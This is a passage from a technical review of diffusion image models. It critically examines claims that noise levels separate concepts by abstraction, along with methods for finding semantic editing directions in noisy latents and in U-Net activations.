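Kong and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two-valued hidden concepts. They measured success by the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds all the true links and no false ones. Their search algorithm scored 0.93 to 0.98 on nine graphs, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method that can't handle higher-level concepts. On seven other graphs it scored 0.73 to 1.00, compared with 0 to 0.63 for a method designed for linear relationships. These tests support the theorems but didn't use a diffusion model.

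### A degraded copy or an abstraction

The theorems do not mention noise either. To connect them to latent diffusion, Kong and colleagues treat the clean compressed code as the bottom-level concepts $d$. The shrinking half of the U-Net then turns a noisy code into higher-level concepts, and the expanding half combines these with the prompt to restore the clean code. In their example, strong noise destroys the texture of sand and the shapes of waves but preserves the beach and the sunrise. They say that the connection holds only "in an intuitive sense" and that their theory gives no guarantee for latent diffusion. (Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model in their experiments, also uses continuous codes, so treating them as discrete concepts is an approximation.)

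One objection is that a noisy image is a degraded copy and not an abstraction. An abstraction keeps what a group of images have in common and drops the rest, whereas a noisy latent is a faint version of one particular image. For two images $A$ and $B$, the KL divergence between the distributions of their noisy latents is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{SNR}(t)\,\|A - B\|^2.$$

How easily two images can be told apart from their noisy latents depends only on the SNR and the distance between the images in pixel values. If an image of a black dog is further from one of a white dog than from one of a black cat, the two dogs are easier to tell apart than the black dog and the cat at every noise level. A noise level that preserved "dog" but removed the colour would have to make the two dogs harder to tell apart than the black dog and the cat.

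Kong and colleagues can answer this because they locate the concepts in the network's activations, not in the noisy image. A network that has learned what dogs and cats look like could give two noisy dogs similar activations even when their pixels differ. Belief propagation treated the grammar's classes in a similar way.

This reply, however, makes the abstraction a property of the network, and the noise level only limits the network's evidence. At low noise, the network has at least as much evidence about the dog as at high noise, because each latent contains whatever emerged at the levels above. The training loss doesn't directly reward dropping the general concept when the specific one becomes visible. A direct test would check whether activations at high noise are similar for all dogs and different for cats, and whether the groups of images with similar activations become narrower as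 the noise falls.

The second step of the argument also depends on the type of noise. Falck and colleagues' EqualSNR process removes coarse and fine frequencies together from the same images, so a hierarchy in the data cannot determine the order of removal by itself. With ordinary flat noise, the order might come from the power spectrum rather than the concepts.

Even with ordinary noise, low-level features can remain after the class changes. In an experiment by Sclocchi and colleagues, the dog in an image became a jaguar, but its ears and paws remained. Kong and colleagues cite this experiment among the work linking early steps to coarse features and late steps to fine ones, but Sclocchi and colleagues present it as evidence against such a simple order. At most, noise removes low-level concepts first on average.

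### Ranking concepts by the last step that works

Kong and colleagues ranked concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4 by adding a word to the prompt at different steps of a 50-step generation and looking for the last step at which it still took effect. They counted a concept as higher in the hierarchy if it had to be added earlier. Adding "dog" to a prompt for a cartoon tree worked at step 0 but not at step 5 or 15, while adding "wide eyes" worked at steps 0 and 5. They concluded that "dog" is a higher-level concept than "eyes".

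In a second experiment, the original prompt described a person. A request for a sketch style worked when it came at step 10, before a request for "wide eyes" at step 20. In the reverse order, the sketch style did not appear. The SNRs in the table come from Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, assuming evenly spaced steps.

| Picture | Words added | Latest step that worked | Earliest step that failed |
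|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | "dog" | 0 (SNR 0.005) | 5 (SNR 0.02) |
| Cartoon | "wide eyes" | 5 (SNR 0.02) | 15 (SNR 0.1) |
| Person | sketch style | 10 (SNR 0.04) | 20 (SNR 0.2) |
| Person | "wide eyes" | 20 (SNR 0.2) | none reported |

A dog is also larger than its eyes, and size alone could produce this ranking. With a spectrum that falls as $1/f^2$, a feature a quarter as wide emerges at an SNR 16 times as high. The cartoon results put the two thresholds at most about a factor of 20 apart, so eyes a little less than a quarter as wide as the dog would explain even the largest gap. A sketch style affects the whole picture, so its early deadline fits the same explanation. Comparing a close-up of an eye with a dog in the distance could separate the effect of size from that of concept level. If "eye" then had the earlier deadline, the ranking would depend on size.

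The two tasks also differ because adding a dog means finding room for a new object, whereas widening eyes may only alter something already in the picture. In the table, "wide eyes" still worked at step 20 for the person but apparently not at step 15 for the cartoon, so the latest step at which it works seems to differ even between these two images.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) studied such deadlines on a much larger scale. They tested about 800 descriptions, with each concept in eight contexts, on five models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. For each description, they started with a prompt that lacked the concept, added the concept at a chosen step, and asked a vision-language model whether the finished image showed it. They averaged over several starting noises, excluding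 any that would have produced the concept anyway.

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour were fixed earliest, while age and gender could still change until the middle of generation. This order fits a hierarchy running from the whole scene to its parts, but it fits the size explanation equally well. Colour's early position is also hard to explain with a hierarchy of abstraction, because colour is a low-level feature.

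Context strongly affected the deadlines. A small change, such as moving a scene from outdoors to indoors, could turn a late deadline into an early one, and unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to enter especially early. A supporter of the hierarchy could explain this by saying that the animal and the setting depend on each other through some higher concept, so an unlikely pair takes longer to arrange. If so, a deadline measures how well a concept fits the rest of the picture as well as any level of its own. Models trained with rectified flow, a form of flow matching, generally needed the concept earlier than other models did.

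To find causal links between concepts, Kong and colleagues compared pictures from two prompts that differed in one word. In a scene with a dog and a tree, changing "a dog" to "a big dog" changed the eyes a lot but not the branches. They inferred a link from "dog" to "eyes" but none from "dog" to "branch". But a bigger dog has bigger eyes for purely geometric reasons. In their own model, size is one of the continuous quantities in $c$ and not part of the concept hierarchy, so the test didn't change the concept "dog". Replacing the dog with another animal of the same size would have been more informative.

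Their edits to the network's activations avoid some of these problems because they do not rely on wording. Using a method by Park and colleagues, they found directions without using labels and shifted the output of the U-Net's downsampling half along them. Shifts at the highest noise level, $T$, changed a dog's breed, an animal's species or a person's gender. Shifts at $0.6T$, where the SNR is about 0.2, changed a dog's collar, a cat's eyes or the pattern on a shirt.

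These edits show that the same network can produce broad changes at high noise and local ones at lower noise, but the evidence consists of illustrated examples. Breed is a lower-level concept than species, yet both changed at $T$. The edits at $T$ and $0.6T$ again differ mostly in the size of the features they change.

Kong and colleagues also found that attention weights become sparser as generation proceeds, which they interpret as a move to more local concepts. A simpler explanation for local attention at low noise is that neighbouring pixels then contain most of the information a denoiser needs.

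### Peaks of the noisy density as prototypes

So far, "level" has referred to parts (eyes are parts of a dog), kinds (a collie is a kind of dog), and styles, such as sketch, that apply to the whole picture. Another approach focuses on kinds and looks for them in the shape of the noisy density, without using prompts.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, treat each peak, or *mode*, of the noisy density as a concept prototype. To find one, they add noise to an image and then climb uphill while holding the noise level fixed. The uphill direction is the *score*, the gradient of the log-density, which comes directly from the denoiser's estimate:

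$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{a_t\hat{x}_0 - x_t}{s_t^2}.$$

The climb stops where $x_t = a_t\hat{x}_0$, so the latent divided by $a_t$ equals the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. A peak therefore looks free of noise even when typical latents at that level are very noisy. The same condition gave the peaks in the two-point example.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing, the peaks at low noise resemble individual items. As the noise grows, the peaks merge into coarser prototypes that Wang and colleagues describe as class-like. They show this in a series of pictures but do not measure how closely the merged peaks match the classes.

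A prototype without noise can still be a blend. In the two-point example, the peaks turn grey as they merge, although the data contain only black and white. Wang and colleagues argue that peaks lie close to clean images, but their argument assumes that neighbouring peaks are far apart compared with the noise. That assumption fails where peaks merge, and the coarser levels come from this merging.

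Adding noise can also create a peak. If the data are three equally common points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, then at a noise of 0.72 the density has four peaks, one near each corner and one in the middle. With slightly more noise, only the middle peak remains. One can still draw a tree by following each point uphill at successive noise levels, but at some levels the tree includes a concept, the middle peak, that did not come from merging others. Which peaks merge first also depends on the pixel distances between images and on the noise, as in the nested groups of Li and Chen, so the tree need not match the concepts people use.

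Wang and colleagues tested whether the peaks help to generate new combinations of familiar attributes. ColorMNIST has digits in four colours on four backgrounds, which gives 160 combinations, and they left 40 of them out of training. From one example of a missing combination, the method finds peaks at several noise levels, selects three, and multiplies Gaussians fitted around them to guide the sampler. The table compares the results with other images of the same combination.

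| Method | ColorMNIST, FID (lower is better) | CelebA, FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Three combined peaks | 102.9 | 140.3 |
| Three nearest trained classes | 181.0 | 191.9 |
| Fixed Gaussian around the example | 254.9 | 147.5 |

The peaks clearly help with coloured digits. On CelebA faces, their advantage over a Gaussian around the example is small, and the Gaussian does better on a separate score that balances realism and variety, at 20.2% against 15.6%. Peaks therefore retain useful information about an image, such as the digit and its colours, but the results provide little evidence of a hierarchy because all three chosen peaks could come from similar noise levels.

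### The comparison with Cobweb

*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) compares the tree of merging peaks with Cobweb, a model of human concept formation that Fisher introduced in 1987. Cobweb receives examples one at a time and sorts each down a tree of concepts. At every node it can add the example to an existing child, create a new child, merge two children or split one. It chooses the option that most increases *category utility*, the mutual information between an example's features and the concept that contains it. In the paper's version, each node summarises its members with a Gaussian.

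Psychologists have found that people have a preferred level in such trees, called the *basic level*. People usually call an animal a dog, not a collie or a mammal, because "dog" is both informative and distinctive. Wang and colleagues look for this level with a measure of distinctiveness:

$$D(c) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x|c)\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

A very broad concept hardly differs from the data as a whole, so its distinctiveness is close to zero. A very narrow concept scores badly on new images because few of them fall near its prototype.

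They fitted the diffusion model and Cobweb to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the diffusion model, they followed each test image through the peaks found at successive noise levels and measured how well the Gaussian at each peak predicted the image. On both datasets, distinctiveness was highest near timestep 150 for the diffusion model and at depth three for Cobweb.

They then paired each Cobweb concept with the nearest peak and added the leftover peaks to the nearest pairs. For each pair, they compared the mix of true classes among the members of the two concepts.

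| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion peaks at the basic level | 150 | 108 |
| Cobweb concepts at the basic level | 93 | 64 |
| Divergence of matched pairs | 0.45 nats | 0.42 nats |
| Same, weighted by concept size | 0.36 nats | 0.28 nats |

Shuffling the pairs raised the divergence to between 1.5 and 2.1 nats, so the matched concepts agree far better than chance. But shuffling is a weak baseline. Any two methods that group similar-looking digits would produce clusters that each contain mostly one digit, and pairing the nearest clusters would give similar class mixtures. An ordinary clustering method with about 100 clusters would be a better baseline.

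The number of concepts also makes "basic level" a doubtful name. Both datasets have ten classes, so the diffusion model has on average 15 prototypes per digit and about 11 per type of clothing. A digit prototype is closer to a style of writing a 2 than to the category "2". Wang and colleagues did not collect human judgements on these images, so the study compares diffusion with a model of human categorisation rather than with people.

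A peak at an intermediate noise level would be unsurprising even if there were no basic level. Wang and colleagues themselves explain the peak as a trade-off between bias and variance, which arises whenever someone smooths a finite dataset to predict new examples. The best amount of smoothing usually shrinks as the dataset grows. If that holds here, more training images would move the basic level to lower noise even though the categories stayed the same.

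They also describe both models as maximising information about the data. Cobweb does this by choosing which concepts to form, but training a diffusion model cannot change how much information its latents contain, because the encoder is fixed.

Wang and colleagues consider timestep 150 consistent with the noise level at which a sample commits to its class. On the common linear schedule, this timestep has an SNR of about 3.7. For two MNIST classes, the rule of Biroli and colleagues gives a commitment SNR of about 0.15, roughly 25 times lower. Part of the gap may arise because ten digits should take less noise to confuse than a well-separated pair. Still, the term "intermediate" is too broad to establish that the two levels coincide.

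Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal intervals of timesteps do not correspond to equal changes in abstraction. A timestep's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also depends on the noise schedule, and switching to a cosine schedule would move the SNR of timestep 150 to near timestep 300. The SNR does not measure abstraction either, because the SNR at which a feature emerges depends on the size of the image.

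One proposed remedy is to space the noise levels by equal gains in category utility. This would make the levels easier to compare with human concepts. But because the measure of abstraction would determine the spacing, equal spacing would not be evidence that noise separates concepts by level.

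## Editing directions in the noisy image

In some generative models, a user can change one attribute of an image, such as a person's age, by adding a vector called a *semantic direction* to the image's latent code. Researchers have long used semantic directions in VAEs and in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that turns a short random code into an image in a single pass. If the levels of a diffusion model separate broad concepts from narrow ones, the noisy image $x_t$ might have semantic directions too, which would change the subject at high noise and its details at low noise.

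### Moving the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, $x_T$ alone fixes the image, so it is the obvious place to start. Editing a real photograph this way requires the $x_T$ that would generate it. *DDIM inversion* finds this by running the sampler backwards. Write $u_t = x_t/a_t$ for the rescaled latent and $\rho_t = s_t/a_t$ for the standard deviation of its noise. The sampler's step then rearranges to

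$$u_t = u_{t-1} + (\rho_t - \rho_{t-1})\,\hat{e}(x_t).$$

The noise estimate on the right depends on $x_t$, which is unknown. DDIM inversion uses the estimate at $x_{t-1}$ instead, which is nearly the same if the steps are small. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, note that this becomes accurate only with many steps, such as 1,000, and that the small errors often add up under classifier-free guidance. Some later methods reduce the error by putting the new $x_t$ back into the formula and repeating.

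Given the starting noises of two images, a user can generate images in between. The usual method rotates from one noise to the other, $\cos\theta\, z_1 + \sin\theta\, z_2$, which keeps the variance at 1 and follows the surface of a sphere. A plain average doesn't work well, because averaging two independent Gaussian noises halves their variance and the denoiser isn't trained on such weak noise at level $T$. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) adds a training loss that encourages the model to preserve distances on the sphere.

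Interpolation changes everything that differs between the two images, so it does not isolate an attribute. Features also change at different rates. For a Gaussian feature of variance $V$, the ideal deterministic sampler multiplies the starting value by $\sqrt{V}$, so the feature changes smoothly along the path. But the black-or-white pixel flips when its starting value crosses zero.

Changing a single coordinate of $x_T$ is even less useful. Lee, Lee and colleagues report in *Diffusion Models with Grouped Latents for Interpretable Latent Space* that it produces no meaningful variation. A 256 × 256 image has 196,608 colour values, and its starting noise vector has a length of about 443, so changing one value by a full standard deviation barely moves the vector. For images with Gaussian statistics, the result would be a faint smudge around one pixel, unrelated to attributes such as age or species.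 The change would spread into a smudge because a single pixel contains every spatial frequency in equal amounts and the sampler amplifies the low ones most. Lee and colleagues propose giving groups of coordinates their own noise schedules. They describe the result as a hierarchy of abstraction when the groups are frequency bands, although the design itself imposes that order.

### Low frequencies and layout

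Broad, low-frequency patterns in the starting noise have a clearer effect. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) generates an image for each of 10,000 COCO captions using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with guidance, then inverts the images without guidance to recover starting noise. The recovered noise differs from the original far less than two random noises differ from each other, and the difference is mostly in the low frequencies. This small difference is still enough to reproduce a guided image without guidance.

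The next experiment trained a network to make this small correction directly, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. Without guidance, ordinary noise gave an FID of 42.71 and corrected noise gave 11.39, slightly better than the 13.38 of ordinary noise with guidance. On each of four sets of prompts, the correction also achieved about four fifths of guidance's improvement in CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt.

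These scores show that small changes in $x_T$ matter, but the evidence that they control *layout* is visual. In pictures for the prompt "a photo of corgi", the corrections act as a rough plan of the image, and the plan differs for each starting noise. This may work because Stable Diffusion's schedule ends at an SNR of about 0.005, where the lowest frequencies of an image are still partly visible, so the network has probably learned to infer layout from faint low-frequency patterns. Because the correction depends on both the prompt and the particular noise, a user could not name it and reuse it as an editing direction.

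### What the denoiser's Jacobian measures

At intermediate noise levels, calculus gives a more systematic way to find directions. A small move in $x_t$ changes the weights in the ideal denoiser's average of the compatible clean images, $\hat{x}_0$. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the weight of a candidate $x_0$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{a_t}{s_t^2}\,(x_0 - \hat{x}_0).$$

Candidates that lie further than the average in the direction of the move gain weight, and those on the other side lose it. Recomputing the average with the new weights gives

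$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_0|x_t) = \frac{s_t^2}{a_t}\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}.$$

The derivative on the right is the denoiser's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output value changes per unit change in each input value. The covariance on the left describes how the images compatible with $x_t$ differ from one another. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which these images differ most, and so the ones $x_t$ determines least. Moving $x_t$ along these directions changes the estimate most.

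We can check the formula on the black-or-white pixel, whose ideal estimate is $\tanh(a_t x_t/s_t^2)$. The formula turns the slope of this estimate into a variance of $1-\hat{x}_0^2$, which is correct for a quantity that can only be +1 or −1. For a noisy value of 0.5, the variance is about 0.97 at an SNR of 0.11 and below 0.001 at an SNR of 9. In *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, Wang and colleagues use the same identity to give each peak of the noisy density a width and shape.

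The leading directions depend on the noise level. The table shows the average variance that remains after observing $x_t$ for three features: the large and small Gaussian features from earlier, with variances of 100 and 1, and a feature that is always +10 or −10, which also has a variance of 100.

| SNR | Large Gaussian feature | Two-valued feature (±10) | Small Gaussian feature |
|---|---|---|---|
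| 0.01 | 50 | 45 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 | almost 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.100 | almost 0 | 0.091 |

At an SNR of 0.1, the large Gaussian feature has ten times as much undecided variance as the small one, so it dominates the edits. At an SNR of 10, the two variances are nearly equal because both approach $1/\mathrm{SNR}$. Coarse directions therefore stand out only at high noise. The large feature never has less undecided variance than the small one, but an image has many more fine features than coarse ones, and when their variances are nearly equal, small errors in the network can change which ranks first.

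The two-valued feature drops from near the top of the ranking to the bottom as the SNR rises from 0.01 to 0.1, because at 0.1 most noisy values leave little doubt about its sign. A category therefore disappears from the leading directions once it is clear from the noisy image, while brightness or size can still be adjusted at higher SNRs.

### Directions from the bottleneck

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, look for directions with a different Jacobian. They start from the activations $h$ at the bottleneck, the deepest layer of a U-Net, where earlier work had found that ordinary straight-line distances work well. They then measure a small move $v$ in $x_t$ by the change it causes in those activations:

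$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^\top J^\top J\, v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}.$$

This is a *pullback metric*, which measures distance in one space by the resulting distance in another. Two noisy images can be far apart in pixels but close in this metric if they produce similar activations in the network. A singular value decomposition of $J$ gives perpendicular directions in the noisy image, ordered by how much they change the activations. The full Jacobian is too large to compute, so Park and colleagues approximate its top 50 directions, which takes three or four minutes on one graphics card.

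To edit a photograph, one inverts it, runs the sampler down to a chosen noise level $t$, changes the noisy image $x_t$ once, and lets the deterministic sampler finish. Adding the editing direction $v$ directly to $x_t$ sometimes produced noisy pictures. Adding instead the change that $v$ causes in the network's noise estimate gave cleaner ones, though it is unclear why.

In models without prompts, edits at level $T$ changed broad attributes such as age and species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed the colour of a nose or a facial expression. The editing directions shifted from low to high spatial frequencies as the noise fell. The covariance calculation predicts this kind of shift from the sizes of features alone.

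Even the fine edits took place at high noise. On the linear schedule used for these models, the SNR at $0.6T$ is about 0.027, lower than the SNR at which the ImageNet photographs in Sclocchi and colleagues' study typically lost their class. The subject stays the same because the deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, so the rest of $x_t$ preserves it while one detail changes.

A control experiment compared these edits with random ones. Adding a random vector to $x_t$ degraded the image, but adding its projection onto the space spanned by the 50 directions produced a recognisable change, such as a different pose. The space as a whole is evidently meaningful. But if random combinations of its directions also produce recognisable changes, there is less reason to treat the individual singular vectors as the model's own attributes.

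Park and colleagues also tested whether a direction found for one image works on another. They translated the direction into a change in activations, projected this change onto the leading directions of the second image, and translated the result back into a move in $x_t$. This worked consistently at $T$ but poorly at $0.6T$. Across 15 samples, the angles between the spaces of leading directions were smallest at $T$ and grew as the noise fell.

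The covariance identity may explain this. Near pure noise, $x_t$ contains almost no information about the image, so every image in the dataset is compatible with it. The covariance is then that of the entire dataset, whatever the starting noise. At lower noise, each latent has its own set of compatible images and its own leading directions. A direction that works on every face at $T$ may therefore be little more than one of the main ways the training photographs vary. This argument concerns the denoiser's estimate, and it applies to the bottleneck only if the two respond to similar changes.

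Correlations in the training data also affect the edits. In one example, adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man. Female faces with beards are rare in the data, so a direction that adds a beard is likely to also change features that usually accompany beards. The singular vectors are orthogonal in pixel space, but the attributes they change need not be independent.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 was harder to edit. Some directions caused abrupt changes, and those found at $T$ often altered the picture drastically, except in landscapes without a main object. The directions also depended on the prompt. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions shown changed lion-like attributes. Using 50 captions from COCO, Park and colleagues found that the spaces for different prompts stayed dissimilar until about $0.7T$ and then grew more alike. This agrees with other experiments in which the prompt's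 influence declined.

### Editing one region

*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also analyzes the Jacobian of the estimated clean image. Its method, LOCO Edit, changes a chosen region, such as the eyes, and leaves the rest of the image alone. The method depends on two properties of the denoiser.

Few directions matter at middle noise levels. Chen and colleagues counted how many singular values account for 98% of the Jacobian's total squared size. Between 20% and 70% of the noise schedule, the count was less than a tenth of the number of input values, for both U-Nets and transformers. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means at most about 300 directions out of 3,072. Near pure noise and near the clean image, almost every direction was needed to reach 98%.

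The covariance table explains the clean end, where the remaining variances become nearly equal. The noisy end is more surprising, because the covariance of a whole image collection should have relatively few strong directions. Computing the clean estimate there requires dividing by $a_t$, which is close to zero, so the network's errors probably dominate.

The second property is that the estimate responds almost linearly to moves in $x_t$, so doubling a move roughly doubles its effect. At about 70% of the schedule, a linear approximation matched the network's output even for a step of length 40, compared with a length of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 latent. However, the test may overstate the linearity. It compares complete estimates rather than the changes in them, so the score would be good whenever the step had little effect.

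Chen and colleagues prove versions of both properties for data made of Gaussian clusters, each lying in its own low-dimensional subspace at right angles to the others. The number of active directions cannot exceed the total dimension of these subspaces, a result that follows largely from the assumption that the clusters have few dimensions. The bound on the linear approximation's error grows with the SNR and the square of the step size, so linearity is best at high noise. They acknowledge that real networks depart from the theory at both ends of the schedule. In their CIFAR-10 model, the Jacobian was close to symmetric, as a covariance must be, only in the cleanest tenth of the schedule and between its 60% and 70% points.

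The edit itself works as follows:

1. Invert the photograph to a level between 50% and 70% of the schedule and mark the region to change.
2. Compute the five directions in $x_t$ that most affect the estimate inside the region, and choose one, $v$.
3. Compute the five directions that most affect the estimate outside it, and subtract the part of $v$ that lies along them.
4. Rescale the result to unit length, add a multiple of it to $x_t$, and finish with the deterministic sampler.

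Suppose $v$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the surroundings depend only on the first coordinate. Subtracting the component that affects the surroundings leaves $(0, 0.6)$, which becomes $(0, 1)$ after rescaling. Moving in this direction changes the marked region without affecting the surroundings, as long as the linear approximation holds.

Human evaluators judged whether each edit changed the intended feature and preserved everything else. They also judged edits that used a direction found on a different image. Chen and colleagues compared LOCO Edit with several methods, including Blended Diffusion, which uses CLIP to guide edits inside a mask, and NoiseCLR, which learns directions from 100 images.

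| Method | Local edit succeeded | Transferred edit succeeded | Time to find a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% | 79 seconds |
| Blended Diffusion | 55% | not possible | 120 seconds |
| NoiseCLR | 32% | 66% | 1 day |
| Park and colleagues | 32% | 14% | 8 seconds |

LOCO Edit clearly does best at the task it was built for. The comparison is less fair to methods without a mask, because they aim to change the whole image and this test counts such changes as failures. Blended Diffusion kept its images closer to the originals than LOCO Edit did, with an LPIPS distance of 0.03 against 0.08, though it sometimes made no visible edit inside the mask.

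The transfer rate of 91% seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who had little success with transfer at $0.6T$. The datasets may explain part of the difference. Most of the datasets Chen and colleagues used show a centred subject, and the directions they found look like the features they edit. A direction for eyes is shaped like a pair of eyes, in the place where eyes usually are. It still worked when the second face differed in gender or moderately in position, but it did almost nothing to an image without eyes. Such a direction behaves partly like a template tied to pixel positions, so it transfers more easily between aligned faces than between varied photographs.

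Some attributes, such as glasses and curly hair, were difficult to find among the leading directions, so Chen and colleagues used a text prompt to edit them. They computed how the prompt would change the estimate inside the region, then used the Jacobian to turn this change into a move in $x_t$. The two-valued feature in the earlier table suggests why glasses were difficult to find. If the noisy image already makes it almost certain that a face has no glasses, the compatible images hardly vary in that respect, and no leading direction will add them.

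### How much a named direction proves

LOCO Edit and the method of Park and colleagues can both find directions without labels. A person then looks at the edited pictures and decides that a direction means "older" or "larger eyes". But any covariance has leading directions, including that of the phase-scrambled photographs described earlier, which have no recognisable objects. Finding directions that change an image is therefore weak evidence that a model organises images by concept. It would be more convincing to name an attribute in advance, apply one direction to many images, and measure everything that changed. The transfer test comes closest to this, but it used collections of images with similar layouts.

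The directions are also local. Each is computed from the Jacobian at one noisy image and one noise level, so it may not have the same effect over a large step or on a different image. For example, a direction that makes one face look older may not age another face.

There is little evidence on whether these edits work in newer models. Chen and colleagues found similar linearity in a model trained with flow matching but left direct editing of such models to future work. More recently, *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) derived a metric for the noisy space from an existing model, without further training. The paper notes that, unlike the latent space of a VAE or GAN, this space is not low-dimensional, and that straight-line edits often fail because real data are unevenly distributed.

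*The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes two geometries, according to the sampler. With a deterministic sampler, the distance between two latents depends on how much their final images differ. With a stochastic sampler, it depends on how much their distributions of possible images differ. The rate derived above for the weights gives the squared length of a small move $v$ in the second geometry:

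$$\left(\frac{a_t}{s_t^2}\right)^2 v^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(x_0|x_t)\, v.$$

The posterior covariance therefore determines the important directions here as well. At pure noise, $a_t$ is zero and every move has zero length. Moving $x_T$ can turn one image into another under a deterministic sampler, but under a stochastic sampler it leaves the distribution of possible images unchanged. An editable code for a stochastic sampler therefore has to include the noise that the sampler adds later.

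### The noise added at each step

Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues treat all of that noise as the code. A stochastic sampler computes

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t(x_t) + \sigma_t z_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the network's prediction for the next latent and $z_t$ is fresh noise. The starting noise $x_T$ and the noise maps $z_T, \dots, z_1$ together determine the image. With 100 steps, the code consists of 101 maps, each as large as the image, so infinitely many codes produce the same picture.

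It is easy to find one of them. Any sequence of latents that ends at the real image gives a valid code, because the equation can be solved for each $z_t$:

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t(x_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

This reconstructs the image to within rounding error, without the approximation in DDIM inversion. The choice of sequence determines whether the code is useful for editing.

Editing works badly with a sequence that resembles normal sampling, even though that is the natural choice. Even for a generated image whose exact noise maps are known, keeping the maps and changing the prompt alters the picture's structure. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found that shifting all the maps sideways by a few pixels destroyed the structure, when it should have shifted the picture.

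Their alternative draws every $x_t$ directly from the clean image with its own independent noise. In an ordinary forward process, neighbouring latents share most of their noise. For SNRs of 1 and 1.1, the difference between the two rescaled latents has a variance of about 0.09. With independent noise, the variance is about 1.9, or 21 times as large. The maps $z_t$ must account for these larger differences, so they have a higher variance than ordinary noise. The noise in each $x_t$ also enters one map with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, which makes neighbouring maps negatively correlated.

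Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues say that these larger maps "imprint" the image more strongly on the code. Shifting the maps by up to 16 pixels caused only minor damage. Keeping the maps while changing the prompt turned a black car red and a cat with a bow into a dog with a bow, while preserving the photograph's structure. Because the construction is random, repeating it gives several versions of the same edit. *LEDITS* (2023) combines these maps with a method that steers each denoising step towards or away from a described concept.

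The original noise maps are sampled independently at each level, so they are the closest thing a diffusion model has to a separate code for each layer. If each layer of the hierarchy controlled its own kind of attribute, these maps should have been the easiest to edit. The edit-friendly maps work better, but normal sampling would almost never produce them. They also preserve structure across all the levels together, while the prompt changes the meaning.

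## Editing directions in the denoising network's activations

Directions in the noisy image often work only for one image at one noise level, and some leave the picture full of noise. Many researchers therefore edit the activations inside the denoiser. In a U-Net, they usually choose the bottleneck, the deepest layer. In one face model, the noisy image has 256 × 256 positions with 3 values each, while the bottleneck has 8 × 8 positions with 512 values each. Each bottleneck position responds to a large part of the picture, so changing it is more likely to alter a feature such as a mouth than a few scattered pixels.

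*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) named the space of these activations *h-space*. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) defines a point in it as the activations from all noise levels together, $h_T, \dots, h_1$. With 1,000 levels, this is about 33 million numbers per image.

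### Why the activations are not latent variables

Despite the phrase "semantic latent space", $h_t$ is not a latent variable of the probabilistic model. The network computes it deterministically from $x_t$, the noise level and any prompt, and the ELBO has no term for it. In a model without prompts, the data-processing inequality therefore implies that $h_t$ cannot contain more information about the image than $x_t$ does, although that information may be easier to use. With a prompt, $h_t$ may also contain information from the text that is missing from $x_t$.

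The bottleneck activations alone do not determine the image, because a U-Net's skip connections carry information around the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two faces while keeping each face's starting noise and sampler noise. High-level features such as gender swapped, but the backgrounds did not.

An edit adds an offset $\Delta h_t$ to the activations during generation. The image therefore depends on the offsets as well as the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds.

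### The asymmetric update

A deterministic sampler's step, $x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + s_{t-1}\,\hat{e}$, uses the noise estimate $\hat{e}$ twice, because the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ also depends on it. Suppose an edit adds $\delta$ to the noise estimate. The clean estimate falls by $\rho_t\delta$, where $\rho_t = s_t/a_t$ as before, and the second term rises. The rescaled latent $u_{t-1}$ changes by

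$$-\rho_t\delta + \rho_{t-1}\delta = -(\rho_t - \rho_{t-1})\,\delta.$$

Neighbouring noise levels are so close that the two effects nearly cancel. At level 500 of the common linear schedule, $\rho_t$ is about 3.43 and $\rho_{t-1}$ about 3.41, so only about $0.02\delta$ remains. Kwon and colleagues prove this cancellation and avoid it with an *asymmetric update*. They use the edited estimate in $\hat{x}_0$ but keep the original $\hat{e}$ in the second term. The latent then changes by $-\rho_t\delta$, which is about 180 times as large as the change when both terms are edited.

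But their theorem concerns a single step, and small changes can add up over a whole run. Haas and colleagues added offsets to both terms and still obtained good edits. They found that the asymmetric update only amplifies an edit, and that adjusting the edit's strength gives very similar results. Their version also needs one pass through the network per step instead of two.

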